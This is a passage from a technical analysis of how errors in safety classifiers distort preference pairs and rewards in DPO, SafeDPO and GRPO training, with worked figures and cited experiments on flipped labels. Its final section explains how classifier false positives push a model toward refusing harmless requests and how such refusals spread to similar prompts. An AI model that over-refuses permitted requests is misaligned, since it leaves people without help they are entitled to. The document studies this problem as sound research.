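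At q = 0.02, the classifier would still be an excellent filter, since 99.9% of the responses it passes are safe, but it would be a poor source of pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) makes the general point that DPO receives only the chosen and rejected responses, so picking good responses and building good training pairs are different objectives, even for a single scoring rule. In its experiments, one rule did best at picking the top response. The researchers predicted that training on that rule's pairs would come within 0.04 of a rival rule's result, but it did not.

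Using a single value of q for all prompts also overstates the share of right pairs. Some prompts invite harm and most don't, so two responses to the same prompt tend to be both safe or both unsafe. Suppose that a quarter of the prompts are harmful and draw an unsafe response 80% of the time, while the rest never do. The average q is still 0.2, but with Llama Guard 3's rates only 28% of the kept pairs are right, while 67% are spurious safe–safe pairs and 5% are spurious unsafe–unsafe pairs. Every pair from a harmless prompt is spurious, and leaving those prompts out would raise the share of right pairs to 82%. It therefore helps to estimate q separately for each type of prompt.

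Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't help with this. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes sampling four responses, scoring them with a judge model, and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. If a classifier with a = 0.12 judged four safe responses instead, it would flag some and pass others 40% of the time, compared with 21% for two responses. If q is the same for every response, the developer gets more right pairs and more spurious pairs in the same proportion as before, because each pair still joins one flagged response to one passed response.

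Requiring a clear gap between the two responses' harm scores may help. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce different verdicts and hence a pair, although the classifier barely distinguishes the responses. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) avoids such pairs by requiring a toxicity score of at most 0.5 for the preferred response and a gap of more than 0.3. This removes close calls but not confident mistakes, and guard models are often overconfident.

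### Mistakes that affect both responses

The calculations so far assume independent errors. In practice, a classifier that wrongly flags one answer about medicine doses will probably flag the other answer to the same prompt too. The verdicts then agree, so the two answers don't form a preference pair. If the verdicts on two safe responses have correlation ρ, the chance that the responses form a pair falls from 2a(1 − a) to 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of spurious safe–safe pairs. In the extreme case, a classifier that reads only the prompt always gives both responses the same verdict and produces no pairs.

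Shared mistakes do more damage when a labelling system has more than two verdicts. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers fixed questions about a prompt, such as its topic and whether it requests a step-by-step procedure, and about each response, such as whether it is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The system drops pairs whose responses get the same verdict. The model answers the questions about each prompt only once, and the system uses those answers to judge both responses.

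Suppose a harmless prompt has two responses, an answer and a refusal. If the language model classifies the prompt correctly, the answer counts as helpful compliance and ranks above the unjustified refusal. If it misclassifies the prompt as a request for a method on a sensitive topic, the answer counts as harmful compliance and ranks below the refusal, which now counts as justified. Reversing the order took two mistakes with separate pass-or-flag verdicts, but here it takes only one mistake about the prompt, made before the system evaluates either response.

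Lyu and Rahmani found such misreadings when they compared the model's answers with the most common answer among six human raters. The model wrongly found a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 of 182 prompts and never missed a real one. Not all of these errors change a pair, because the question matters only for sensitive topics. The researchers also had the same language model judge the responses directly, using the same five verdicts and the same ranking. The two methods disagreed about 93 of the 443 pairs that both could order. If each pair has one right order, one of the methods is wrong about each of the 93, so at least one method reversed 47 or more pairs, over 10% of the total. Neither method is a reliable standard, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors each made.

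### One error is enough under swapping

SafeDPO keeps, swaps or drops existing helpfulness pairs based on their safety labels, so a single wrong label can put a wrong pair into training. The next table shows what would happen if the labels came from a classifier with a = 0.12 and b = 0.04 that makes independent random errors.

| Preferred / other response | Correct treatment | Treated correctly | Wrong pair enters training | Wrongly dropped |
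|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe / safe | Swap | 84.5% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| Safe / unsafe | Keep | 88.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| Safe / safe | Keep | 88.0% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | Drop | 92.2% | 7.8% | none |

SafeDPO's swap is meant for the pairs in the top row, but 15.5% of them are not swapped. In 4% of the top-row pairs, the classifier misses the harm in the preferred response, and the model trains on the pair with the unsafe response still chosen. This probability equals b because SafeDPO keeps such a pair however the classifier labels the other response. In the other 11.5%, the classifier correctly flags the unsafe response but also flags the safe one, so SafeDPO drops the pair. With ShieldGemma's rates, half of the top-row pairs would keep the unsafe response as the chosen one.

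The dropped pairs are a loss too. In one comparison, Kim and colleagues removed every pair with an unsafe preferred response instead of swapping it. An automatic judge rated 62.1% of the resulting model's responses safe, against 97.2% for SafeDPO with the same safety margin. Much of SafeDPO's safety evidently comes from the swapped pairs. Losing about a ninth of them to classifier errors should do far less harm than removing them all, but nobody appears to have measured that harm.

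In the third row, false positives reverse a real judgement about helpfulness in 10.6% of pairs. If the pairs had been built from verdicts alone, the same errors would only have created an arbitrary preference between two safe responses.

### The reward that the pairs imply

Counting pairs shows how much of the data is wrong, but not what a model would learn from it. Working that out requires s(y), the probability that the classifier flags a particular response y. This probability can depend on anything in the response, so the chance of an error no longer has to depend only on whether the response is truly safe.

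Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, and suppose that the classifier's verdicts on them are independent. Then y₁ becomes the chosen response with probability (1 − s(y₁)) · s(y₂), and y₂ with probability (1 − s(y₂)) · s(y₁). In all other cases the developer discards the pair. Among the kept pairs, the odds in favour of y₁ are therefore

[(1 − s(y₁)) / s(y₁)] ÷ [(1 − s(y₂)) / s(y₂)]

The Bradley–Terry model sets the same odds at exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The two expressions match exactly if

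r(y) = log[(1 − s(y)) / s(y)] = −logit s(y)

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. (Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing.) So the kept pairs behave as if a labeller had preferred responses according to how unlikely the classifier was to flag them.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits this algebra to Andrich, who in 1978 considered two candidates sitting the same test. If exactly one passes, the chance that it was a particular candidate follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the difficulty of the test cancels out. Test difficulty corresponds here to any feature of a prompt that raises the log-odds of a flag equally for every response. Such a feature changes how many pairs the developer keeps, but not which response the pairs favour.

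The remaining step, applying the result to a safety classifier and putting the reward into DPO's known solution, is worked out here. It gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [(1 − s(y)) / s(y)]^(1/β)

where π₀ is the reference model and β the KL coefficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove a formula of the same form for preferences about helpfulness: in the best model, the odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β.

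If one safe response has a 5% chance of being flagged and another has a 20% chance, their odds of passing are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1. With β = 1, ideal DPO multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by 4.75. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 4.75 to the tenth power, or nearly six million. If the developer instead used the verdict as a reward of 1 or 0, the average rewards would be 0.95 and 0.80, and the factor at β = 0.1 would be only 4.5. Converting verdicts into pairs greatly enlarges the effect of small differences in flag probability, especially near 0 and 1. No real training run reaches a factor of six million, but the loss keeps moving the model in that direction.

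The formula does not include the base rate q, even though lowering q from 0.2 to 0.02 made most of the pairs spurious in the earlier table. q drops out because random errors give every safe response the same flag probability, a. Each is as likely to be the chosen response in a spurious pair as the rejected one, so with unlimited data these pairs cancel out. With limited data, a model can easily fit accidental patterns in them. From 10,000 sampled pairs at q = 0.02, a developer using a classifier with Llama Guard 3's error rates would keep about 330 right pairs and 2,030 spurious safe–safe ones. If the errors depend on content, the spurious pairs consistently favour one kind of safe response over another, so they do not cancel even with unlimited data. At a low base rate, these pairs make up most of the training data.

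The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The verdicts on two responses are independent, apart from an effect of the prompt that shifts the log-odds of both equally.
- Every flag probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- There is enough data to compare all kinds of responses with one another.
- The model is flexible enough to fit the preferences, and training continues until it does.

Using one verdict in several pairs also makes the data look more informative than it is. If a developer pairs one wrongly flagged response with three passed ones, a single mistake produces three wrong comparisons. In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) estimate the difficulty of exam questions from pairs of pass-or-fail results, and put each result in only one pair so that the comparisons stay independent. To make up for the lost information, they repeat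 the random pairing several times and average the estimates.

### When the classifier never changes its mind

The assumption about flag probabilities usually fails. With a fixed threshold, s(y) is 0 or 1 for any given text, and the implied reward is plus or minus infinity. Real judges are close to perfectly consistent, but not entirely so. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested five general-purpose language models as safety judges at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. Their verdicts still varied at rates between 0.7% and 6.8%.

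If a classifier is perfectly consistent, passed responses beat flagged ones in every comparison. No finite rewards fit such data best, because widening the gap between the rewards of passed and flagged responses always improves the fit slightly. The same problem arises in ordinary paired comparisons. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that the estimated probability of an outcome can reach 0 or 1, in which case the usual estimates do not exist. In DPO, the loss keeps falling as the model makes flagged responses less likely, so the result depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training. Identity preference optimisation, an alternative to DPO, keeps the gap between chosen and rejected responses from growing without bound, as *Suan* (2026) notes.

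The data also contains no comparison between two passed responses, so any division of probability among them fits it equally well, including one that favours harmful responses the classifier misses. If training removed every flagged response and left the proportions among the rest unchanged, then at q = 0.2 unsafe responses would fall from 20% to 1.1% with Llama Guard 3's rates, but only to 12% with ShieldGemma's. The classifier would pass all the remaining unsafe responses, so further training on its verdicts could not reduce them.

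The formula can still be a useful approximation, because what a language model learns from one response carries over to similar ones. If the classifier flags 5% of the responses that the model treats as alike, s(y) is in effect 0.05 for all of them. But this value depends on the model as well as the classifier. If the model learns to tell the flagged 5% from the rest, s(y) is in effect near 1 for the flagged responses and near 0 for the others.

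A developer could also make the verdicts random, flagging each response with probability p, the classifier's stated probability of harm, instead of applying a threshold. Then s(y) = p, and the implied reward is z_safe − z_unsafe, the difference between the raw scores from which the classifier computes p. Any overconfidence in p would carry over directly into this reward. If the correct log-odds of harm are the stated ones divided by a temperature T, then training on the uncorrected scores is equivalent to training on correct ones with β divided by T. The temperatures Hu fitted for general-purpose judges ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so with such a judge the model could move much further from its starting point than the developer intended.

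### One flip rate for pairs, two error rates for responses

Research on wrong preference labels usually describes the errors by a single number, the flip rate ε, which is the probability that the chosen and rejected labels of a pair are the wrong way round. For the kept safe–unsafe pairs,

ε = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

which is 0.6% with Llama Guard 3's rates and 10% with ShieldGemma's. A single number may seem too crude for a labeller who errs more often in one direction. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that for pairs it is enough, under certain conditions.

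Their argument starts with pairs in a fixed order. The label is +1 if the first response is truly better and −1 if the second is. The labeller wrongly records −1 with probability ε₊ when the first response is better, and wrongly records +1 with probability ε₋ when the second is. Now exchange the two responses and reverse the label. The pair contains the same information, and its loss is unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A developer can therefore shuffle the order of every pair at random without affecting training. After the shuffle, the first response is better exactly half the time, and both kinds of mistake have the same rate:

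ε = π₊ε₊ + (1 − π₊)ε₋

where π₊ is the share of the original pairs in which the first response was better. In one of their examples, the first response is better in 80% of pairs and the labeller makes no mistakes about those, but gets half of the others wrong. The flip rate is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

The lemma concerns the average rate. Nishimori and colleagues assume that mistakes do not depend on the content of the responses, but acknowledge that real mistakes often do. If one company's model wrote all the first responses and the labeller favours that company, the bias remains after shuffling, although it no longer shows in the average. The wrong labels are still on pairs in which the other company's model did better, and a model trained on them can learn the favoured style.

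The lemma also does not make a and b interchangeable in general. It removes a difference between the positions in a pair, which are arbitrary, but shuffling the responses does not change whether each one is safe. For safe–unsafe pairs, a and b are interchangeable because swapping them leaves the formula for ε unchanged. But Nishimori and colleagues exclude ties, pairs in which neither response is better, and every spurious pair is a tie on safety. False positives create the safe–safe pairs, and false negatives create the unsafe–unsafe pairs.

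If Llama Guard 3's two error rates were swapped, so that its false positive rate was a = 0.04 and its miss rate was b = 0.12, the flip rate would remain 0.6%. With 20% of responses unsafe (q = 0.2), however, the share of right pairs among those kept would rise from 66% to 82%, because the share of spurious safe–safe pairs would fall from 33% to 15%. Under SafeDPO's rules, the swap would raise the share of unsafe preferred responses that stay in the chosen position from 4% to 12%, and cut the share of safe–safe pairs with a reversed helpfulness judgement from 10.6% to 3.8%.

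## What random errors do to the trained model

Random errors, whose probability depends only on whether a response is truly safe, are the simplest kind to analyse. No real classifier errs in quite this way, but theorists can work out the effects of random errors, and experimenters can create them by flipping labels. The results give a baseline for judging errors that follow a pattern.

### How strongly DPO favours safe responses

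Under DPO, a response's implied reward is the logarithm of its odds of passing the classifier. Those odds are (1 − a)/a for a safe response and b/(1 − b) for an unsafe one, so safe responses lead by

ln[(1 − a)(1 − b) / (ab)]

Llama Guard 3's error rates on the JailbreakBench sample (a = 0.12, b = 0.04) give a lead of ln 176, or 5.2. ShieldGemma's rates (a = 0.10, b = 0.50) give a lead of ln 9, or 2.2. Ideal DPO training divides the lead by β and adds the result to the reference model's log-odds of a safe response.

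Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, so the odds of a safe response are 4 to 1. With β = 1, training on Llama Guard 3's verdicts raises the odds to 704 to 1 and leaves 0.14% of responses unsafe. Training on ShieldGemma's verdicts raises them to 36 to 1 and leaves 2.7% unsafe. With β = 0.1, either classifier's verdicts leave practically no unsafe responses. Training on labels from a classifier that misses half of all unsafe responses can therefore still make a model avoid nearly all of them, provided the misses are random and so give the model no pattern to learn.

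The lead disappears when (1 − a)(1 − b) equals ab, which happens exactly when J = 0. If J is negative, DPO favours unsafe responses. J alone doesn't determine the size of the lead. At J = 0.40, the lead is 1.7 if a and b are both 0.30, and 4.2 if a = 0.01 and b = 0.59. The unequal error rates give a larger lead because a safe–unsafe pair is reversed only if the classifier mislabels both responses.

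### Why spurious pairs still matter

Random spurious pairs cancel out on average, so their number doesn't affect the lead. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the weight of a pair in a DPO update as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the model's current probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. Suppose the model gives one safe response, y₁, a probability ρ of beating another, y₂. Half of the time y₁ is the chosen response, and the update pushes towards it with weight 1 − ρ. The other half of the time the update pushes towards y₂ with weight ρ. The average push towards y₁ is

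½(1 − ρ) − ½ρ = ½ − ρ

This is zero while the model is indifferent and negative once it favours y₁. With enough data, spurious pairs even undo preferences that the model learned by accident.

In practice, a developer usually has each pair only once, in one order. The weight 1 − ρ stays above zero until ρ reaches 1, so every pass through the data pushes the model further towards the response the error favoured. Only similar pairs with the opposite order counteract this, and there may be too few of them.

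For example, with Llama Guard 3's error rates, 10,000 sampled pairs at a base rate of 2% yield about 2,030 spurious safe–safe pairs. Suppose that in half of them exactly one response contains a bulleted list. Lists should win half of these comparisons, but they could win 53% by chance. With β = 0.1, ideal DPO would then more than triple the odds of a list. A feature that separates only 40 of the pairs could win 65% by chance, and its odds would rise almost 500-fold. Real training changes the odds much less, and ten times as much data would cut the chance deviations to about a third. Still, a model trained on mostly spurious pairs can acquire habits unrelated to safety that vary between training runs.

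### Reinforcement learning against a noisy judge

Rad and colleagues study verifiers, but their analysis applies to any judge that rewards a response with 1 or 0. Take a single prompt, and let q be the share of bad responses among those the model gives to it, a share that changes during training. Good responses earn J more than bad ones on average, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, turns this lead into J/σ. With large groups and small training steps, q then changes at the rate

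dq/dt = −η · (J/σ) · q²(1 − q)²

where η is the learning rate, σ = √(R(1 − R)), and R is the share of responses that receive a reward. One factor of q(1 − q) is there because training compares good responses with bad ones, so the model has to produce both. The other reflects the fact that a given change in log-odds hardly moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

Every term except J is positive while the model produces both kinds of response, so the sign of J determines whether the share of bad responses rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero, however noisy the judge is. If J is zero, nothing pushes the share either way, and if J is negative, it rises towards one. Rad and colleagues describe the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow training but don't change where it ends.

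They tested this on Python problems, using 10,239 for training and 594 for validation. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers randomly flipped these at chosen rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with GRPO in groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 steps.

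| J | a (good responses rejected) | b (bad responses rewarded) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a judge so close to chance. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model's responses may have grown too long as it got worse. The training software gives no reward to responses that exceed the length limit, which would have lowered J further. The experiment doesn't show whether noisy runs end up as good as clean ones, because all the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when those with J = 0.3 were still far behind.

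### Which error slows training more

At J = 0.3, the run that rewarded bad responses scored 14.6%, while the run that rejected good ones scored 16.0%, a difference of about eight problems. Rad and colleagues link this gap to the speed of learning late in training, but by their formulas the run that did worse should learn faster at that stage.

A better explanation is that about 87% of the model's responses were bad at the start of training. In the strict run, the judge rejected 70% of good responses and every bad one, so only 4% of responses earned a reward, all of them good. In the lenient run, it accepted every good response and 70% of bad ones, so 74% of responses earned a reward, but five out of six of those were bad. σ was 0.19 in the strict run and 0.44 in the lenient one, so J/σ was 2.3 times as large in the strict run. If every problem is equally hard, groups of eight reduce this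 advantage to about 1.25 times, because nearly three-quarters of the strict run's groups contained no reward and the model learned nothing from them.

The order reverses when most responses are good. If 80% are good, the lenient judge gives the faster start, since it withholds its reward rarely and only from bad responses. On most prompts, a chatbot that has already had some safety training gives mostly good responses, so at equal J, random false positives would slow its training more than random misses would. Rad and colleagues' warning that rewarding bad responses is the more dangerous error is based on a model that failed at most of its problems, so anyone applying it to safety training should first check the base rate of good responses.

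With a KL penalty, random errors affect the final share of unsafe responses as well as the speed of training. The model settles at a share between zero and the reference model's, and longer training does not lower it further. In the standard solution for RLHF, which leaves out GRPO's division by σ, a reward of 1 or 0 raises the log-odds of a safe response by J/β. If β = 0.5 and 20% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, the share falls to 3.3% with a perfect classifier, 4.5% with J = 0.84, and 10% with J = 0.40.

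### When safety competes with helpfulness

Developers seldom train for safety alone. Suppose that the total reward is h(y) + λv(y), where h(y) is a score for helpfulness, v(y) is 1 if the classifier passes the response and 0 if it flags it, and λ is the weight on safety. The average verdict is b for an unsafe response and b + J for a safe one, a relation that Gupta and Joshi give for verifiers in general. The average total reward is therefore

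h(y) + λb + λJ (if y is safe)

h(y) + λb (if y is unsafe)

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the shared term λb has no effect, and the safety term has weight λJ instead of λ. With Llama Guard 3's error rates on the JailbreakBench sample, that weight is 84% of what the developer intended, and with ShieldGemma's it is 40%.

This can change the outcome even with unlimited training. Let λ = 1, and suppose that a harmful answer scores 0.6 higher for helpfulness than the best safe answer to the same prompt. With a perfect classifier, the safe answer's total reward is 0.4 higher than the harmful answer's. With J = 0.84, it is 0.24 higher. With J = 0.40, the harmful answer's reward is 0.20 higher, so training makes that answer more common. A positive J is enough to make a model safer only if nothing else in the reward favours harm. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' condition for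 safe responses always to receive the higher reward is that the penalty C is larger than any possible difference in helpfulness. With random errors, C × J must be larger than that difference.

A developer who knows J can raise the weight from λ to λ/J, multiplying it by 1.2 or 2.5 in these two cases. But this also multiplies the random variation in the reward, and J itself is uncertain. ShieldGemma's miss rate was estimated from 50 unsafe responses and could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, so the right multiplier could be between 1.9 and 3.8.

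### Experiments with flipped preference labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment on wrong preference labels at Google, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's judgements as the truth. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a small model, T5-Large, and grouped them into four pairs. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the small model with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue. They measured how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's, again according to the large reward model.

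Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but not at 50%. Gao and colleagues also tried errors that fall mainly on close pairs and errors from adding random noise to the reward model's scores. At the same flip rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm. Strengthening the KL penalty generally didn't help, and sometimes made things worse.

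Safe–unsafe pairs from a classifier usually fall where this curve is shallow. Their flip rate is 0.6% with Llama Guard 3's error rates and 10% with ShieldGemma's. A classifier that errs equally often on safe and unsafe responses would have to misjudge about 40% of them to reach a flip rate of 30%. The experiment did not test spurious pairs, since one response in each of its pairs had the higher true score.

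Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain when a model can shrug off random flips. They picture each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, based on the model's internal representation of it. Prompts with opposite correct preferences form two clusters, and each response is a single word. Their theorem covers DPO and several related methods. If the clusters are far enough apart and training stops after a limited number of steps, the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong stays close to zero for flip rates up to

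½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

where N is the number of training examples, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and O(·) hides a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. More data moves the limit closer to one half: going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 shrinks the gap by a factor of 2.7. Loose clusters widen it, from 2 times the square root at γ = 2 to 11 times at γ = 0.2.

At a flip rate of exactly one half, the average error must be one half. If the error curve stays flat over most of the range below that, it must rise steeply near the end, which is roughly the shape that Gao and colleagues observed. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about a model's own attitudes, using three methods with ten runs of each, and found that how quickly performance falls as the flip rate rises depends on how the data are distributed. This suggests that random errors in safety labels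 do little harm where the line between safe and unsafe is obvious, and more where responses lie close to it. The condition on training time matters too, because a model that trains for long enough can memorise the flipped labels.

Some labelling errors leave the order of responses intact. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Earlier methods give each grade a fixed number, for instance by treating "significantly better" as a 95% chance that the preferred response is better. The paper's method instead learns from the data how large a difference in reward corresponds to each grade. If a labeller consistently exaggerates, the learned boundaries between grades can shift to absorb this while the ranking of responses stays the same. Learned boundaries should therefore help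 a developer who turns an overconfident classifier's score gaps into grades, because the errors would mostly be exaggerations. But moving the boundaries cannot correct a random flip, which puts the wrong response ahead.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

Reinforcement learning can work even when many rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They used no KL penalty and trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all four responses, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.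 At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, collapsing when only 30% of questions were reversed, according to Gupta and Joshi. J was 0.4, which in theory should at worst have slowed learning.

The damage also depends on whether errors affect single responses or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on simple programming problems. When they reversed the results of whole groups, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's at flip rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40% and above. With only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. But reversing 10% of the results for individual responses or individual tests lowered the best score by 3.6 and 4.6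 points, respectively. A second model, GLM4 9B, lost 3.9 and 3.0 points. Each of these comparisons uses one or two noisy runs.

Plesner and colleagues point out that reversing all the rewards in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so the responses in the group keep their correct order on average. If every response in a group succeeds, the reversal marks them all as failures, and neither version gives GRPO a training signal. Independent errors can give equally successful responses different rewards. If eight responses all succeed and each result has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 57% of groups will contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses.

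In GRPO, the counterpart of a spurious pair is a group of safe responses in which the classifier flags at least one. With a false positive rate of a = 0.12 and independent errors, this happens in 64% of groups of eight safe responses. If 2% of responses are unsafe, 85% of groups contain only safe responses, so over half of all groups would push the model in a direction set only by classifier errors. If the errors are random, these pushes cancel on average, but each one adds variance. GRPO also gives a lone flag a large weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

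Lv and colleagues, by contrast, thought that errors on single responses make rewards sparser but have little effect on the result, so they reversed the rewards for every response to a question. The difference in training methods may explain part of the disagreement, since PPO as Lv and colleagues used it doesn't compare a response only with other responses to the same question. The results of Plesner and colleagues are more relevant to a developer using GRPO with a safety classifier, because the classifier judges responses one at a time.

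### Why some models tolerate more errors than others

How well a model tolerates random errors depends partly on what it can already do before training. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Qwen-2.5-7B still reached 70.2% on MATH-500, although its score later fell as its reasoning grew too long to finish. Training had mostly brought out an ability the model already had, and a very poor reward was enough to do that. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's low tolerance to its weaker reasoning.

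Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The fit between model and task also matters. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), misleading rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks.

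Some of the reported tolerance may therefore be specific to Qwen models and old mathematics tests. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model. Similarly, in safety training, a chatbot that already knows how to refuse harmful requests could improve on a safety test even if the classifier's verdicts taught it very little. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a run with random rewards, which would show whether this had happened.

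The training set-up accounts for other differences. In one set of reviewed experiments, independent random flips lowered the final score by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, which both turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also lacked clipping, a standard limit on how much a single update can change the probability of a response. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score with random flips by about 6 points.

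The damage can also appear on one measure but not another. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 40% of groups, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt fell from 81% to 76%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts was the same as in the clean run.

Finally, errors had a good chance of canceling out in their experiments because the researchers drew new ones each time a prompt was repeated. The errors of a classifier with a fixed threshold average out only if the model keeps producing responses different enough to receive different labels.

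## False positives and the refusal of harmless requests

A real classifier flags some kinds of safe responses more often than others, so its false positives don't cancel out on average as random ones would. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a computer. A classifier will occasionally flag a helpful answer because it repeats words that also occur in harmful text, but a refusal contains almost nothing to flag. Both responses are safe, so a perfect classifier would pass both and the developer would drop the pair. An imperfect classifier sometimes flags only one of them, and the refusal then nearly always becomes the chosen response.

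### The odds in favour of refusing

Take harmless requests on alarming subjects, and suppose that the classifier flags 5% of helpful answers to them and 0.1% of refusals (both figures are invented). In 1,000 pairs of one answer and one refusal, it flags only the answer about 50 times and only the refusal about once. The odds that a surviving pair favours the refusal are

(0.999 / 0.001) ÷ (0.95 / 0.05) = 999 / 19 ≈ 53

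Ideal DPO training multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by 53 to the power 1/β. If that model refuses 2% of these requests, training with β = 1 raises the share to 52%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to almost 100%. Using the verdict directly as a reward of 1 or 0 has a much smaller effect. Refusals then receive an average reward of 0.999 and compliant answers 0.95, so at β = 0.1 the share of refusals rises only from 2% to 3.2%.

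The overall false positive rate a barely reflects this. If these requests make up 2% of the prompts, the wrongly flagged answers to them add only 0.1 percentage points to a. The flag rate for refusals matters just as much and is hard to measure. If the classifier flags one refusal in a sample of 1,000 refusals, the 95% interval for the true flag rate gives odds from about 9 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1.

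Harmful answers that the classifier misses do not offset this bias toward refusal. If the classifier passes a harmful answer, it will almost certainly pass a refusal of the same request too, so the verdicts match and the developer drops the pair. The harmful answer is preferred only if the classifier passes it and flags the refusal. When pairs are built from verdicts alone, refusals are therefore correctly preferred on harmful prompts and wrongly preferred in most comparisons on harmless ones.

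At first, few comparisons may be between an answer and a refusal. A model that refuses 2% of these requests seldom produces both for the same prompt, and such mixed pairs make up only about 2% of the pairs that remain. Most of the others compare two answers, which can still teach the model to prefer guarded wording. But if the model comes to refuse 30% of the requests, mixed pairs make up 31% of the remaining pairs. The pressure to refuse would therefore grow if a developer sampled new pairs in every round.

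### How refusals spread to other prompts

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with prompts that look harmful but are not. The best-known sets are XSTest, with 250 handwritten harmless prompts that experts checked, and OR-Bench, with about 80,000 prompts that a language model wrote and several models checked. Most studies use a hard subset of OR-Bench with 1,319 prompts. XSTest and OR-Bench also include harmful prompts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

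Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used these sets to study how refusals spread. They trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. As training went on, the models' refusal rates for toxic and seemingly toxic prompts rose together. By the end, the models refused between 21% and 34% of XSTest's harmless prompts and between 28% and 66% of OR-Bench's.

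In Lu and colleagues' explanation, training a model to refuse prompt x changes its probability of refusing another prompt x′ roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. They compute K by multiplying together the gradients of the model's outputs for each prompt (the directions in which small parameter changes would alter those outputs). In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, the similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high from the start and hardly changed during training. Training the model to refuse a toxic prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse similar harmless ones.

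A false positive should make refusals spread even further to harmless requests, because it attaches a refusal to a prompt that is itself harmless and probably has more harmless neighbours than a toxic prompt does. Lu and colleagues did not test this, because every refusal in their training data was meant for a toxic prompt.

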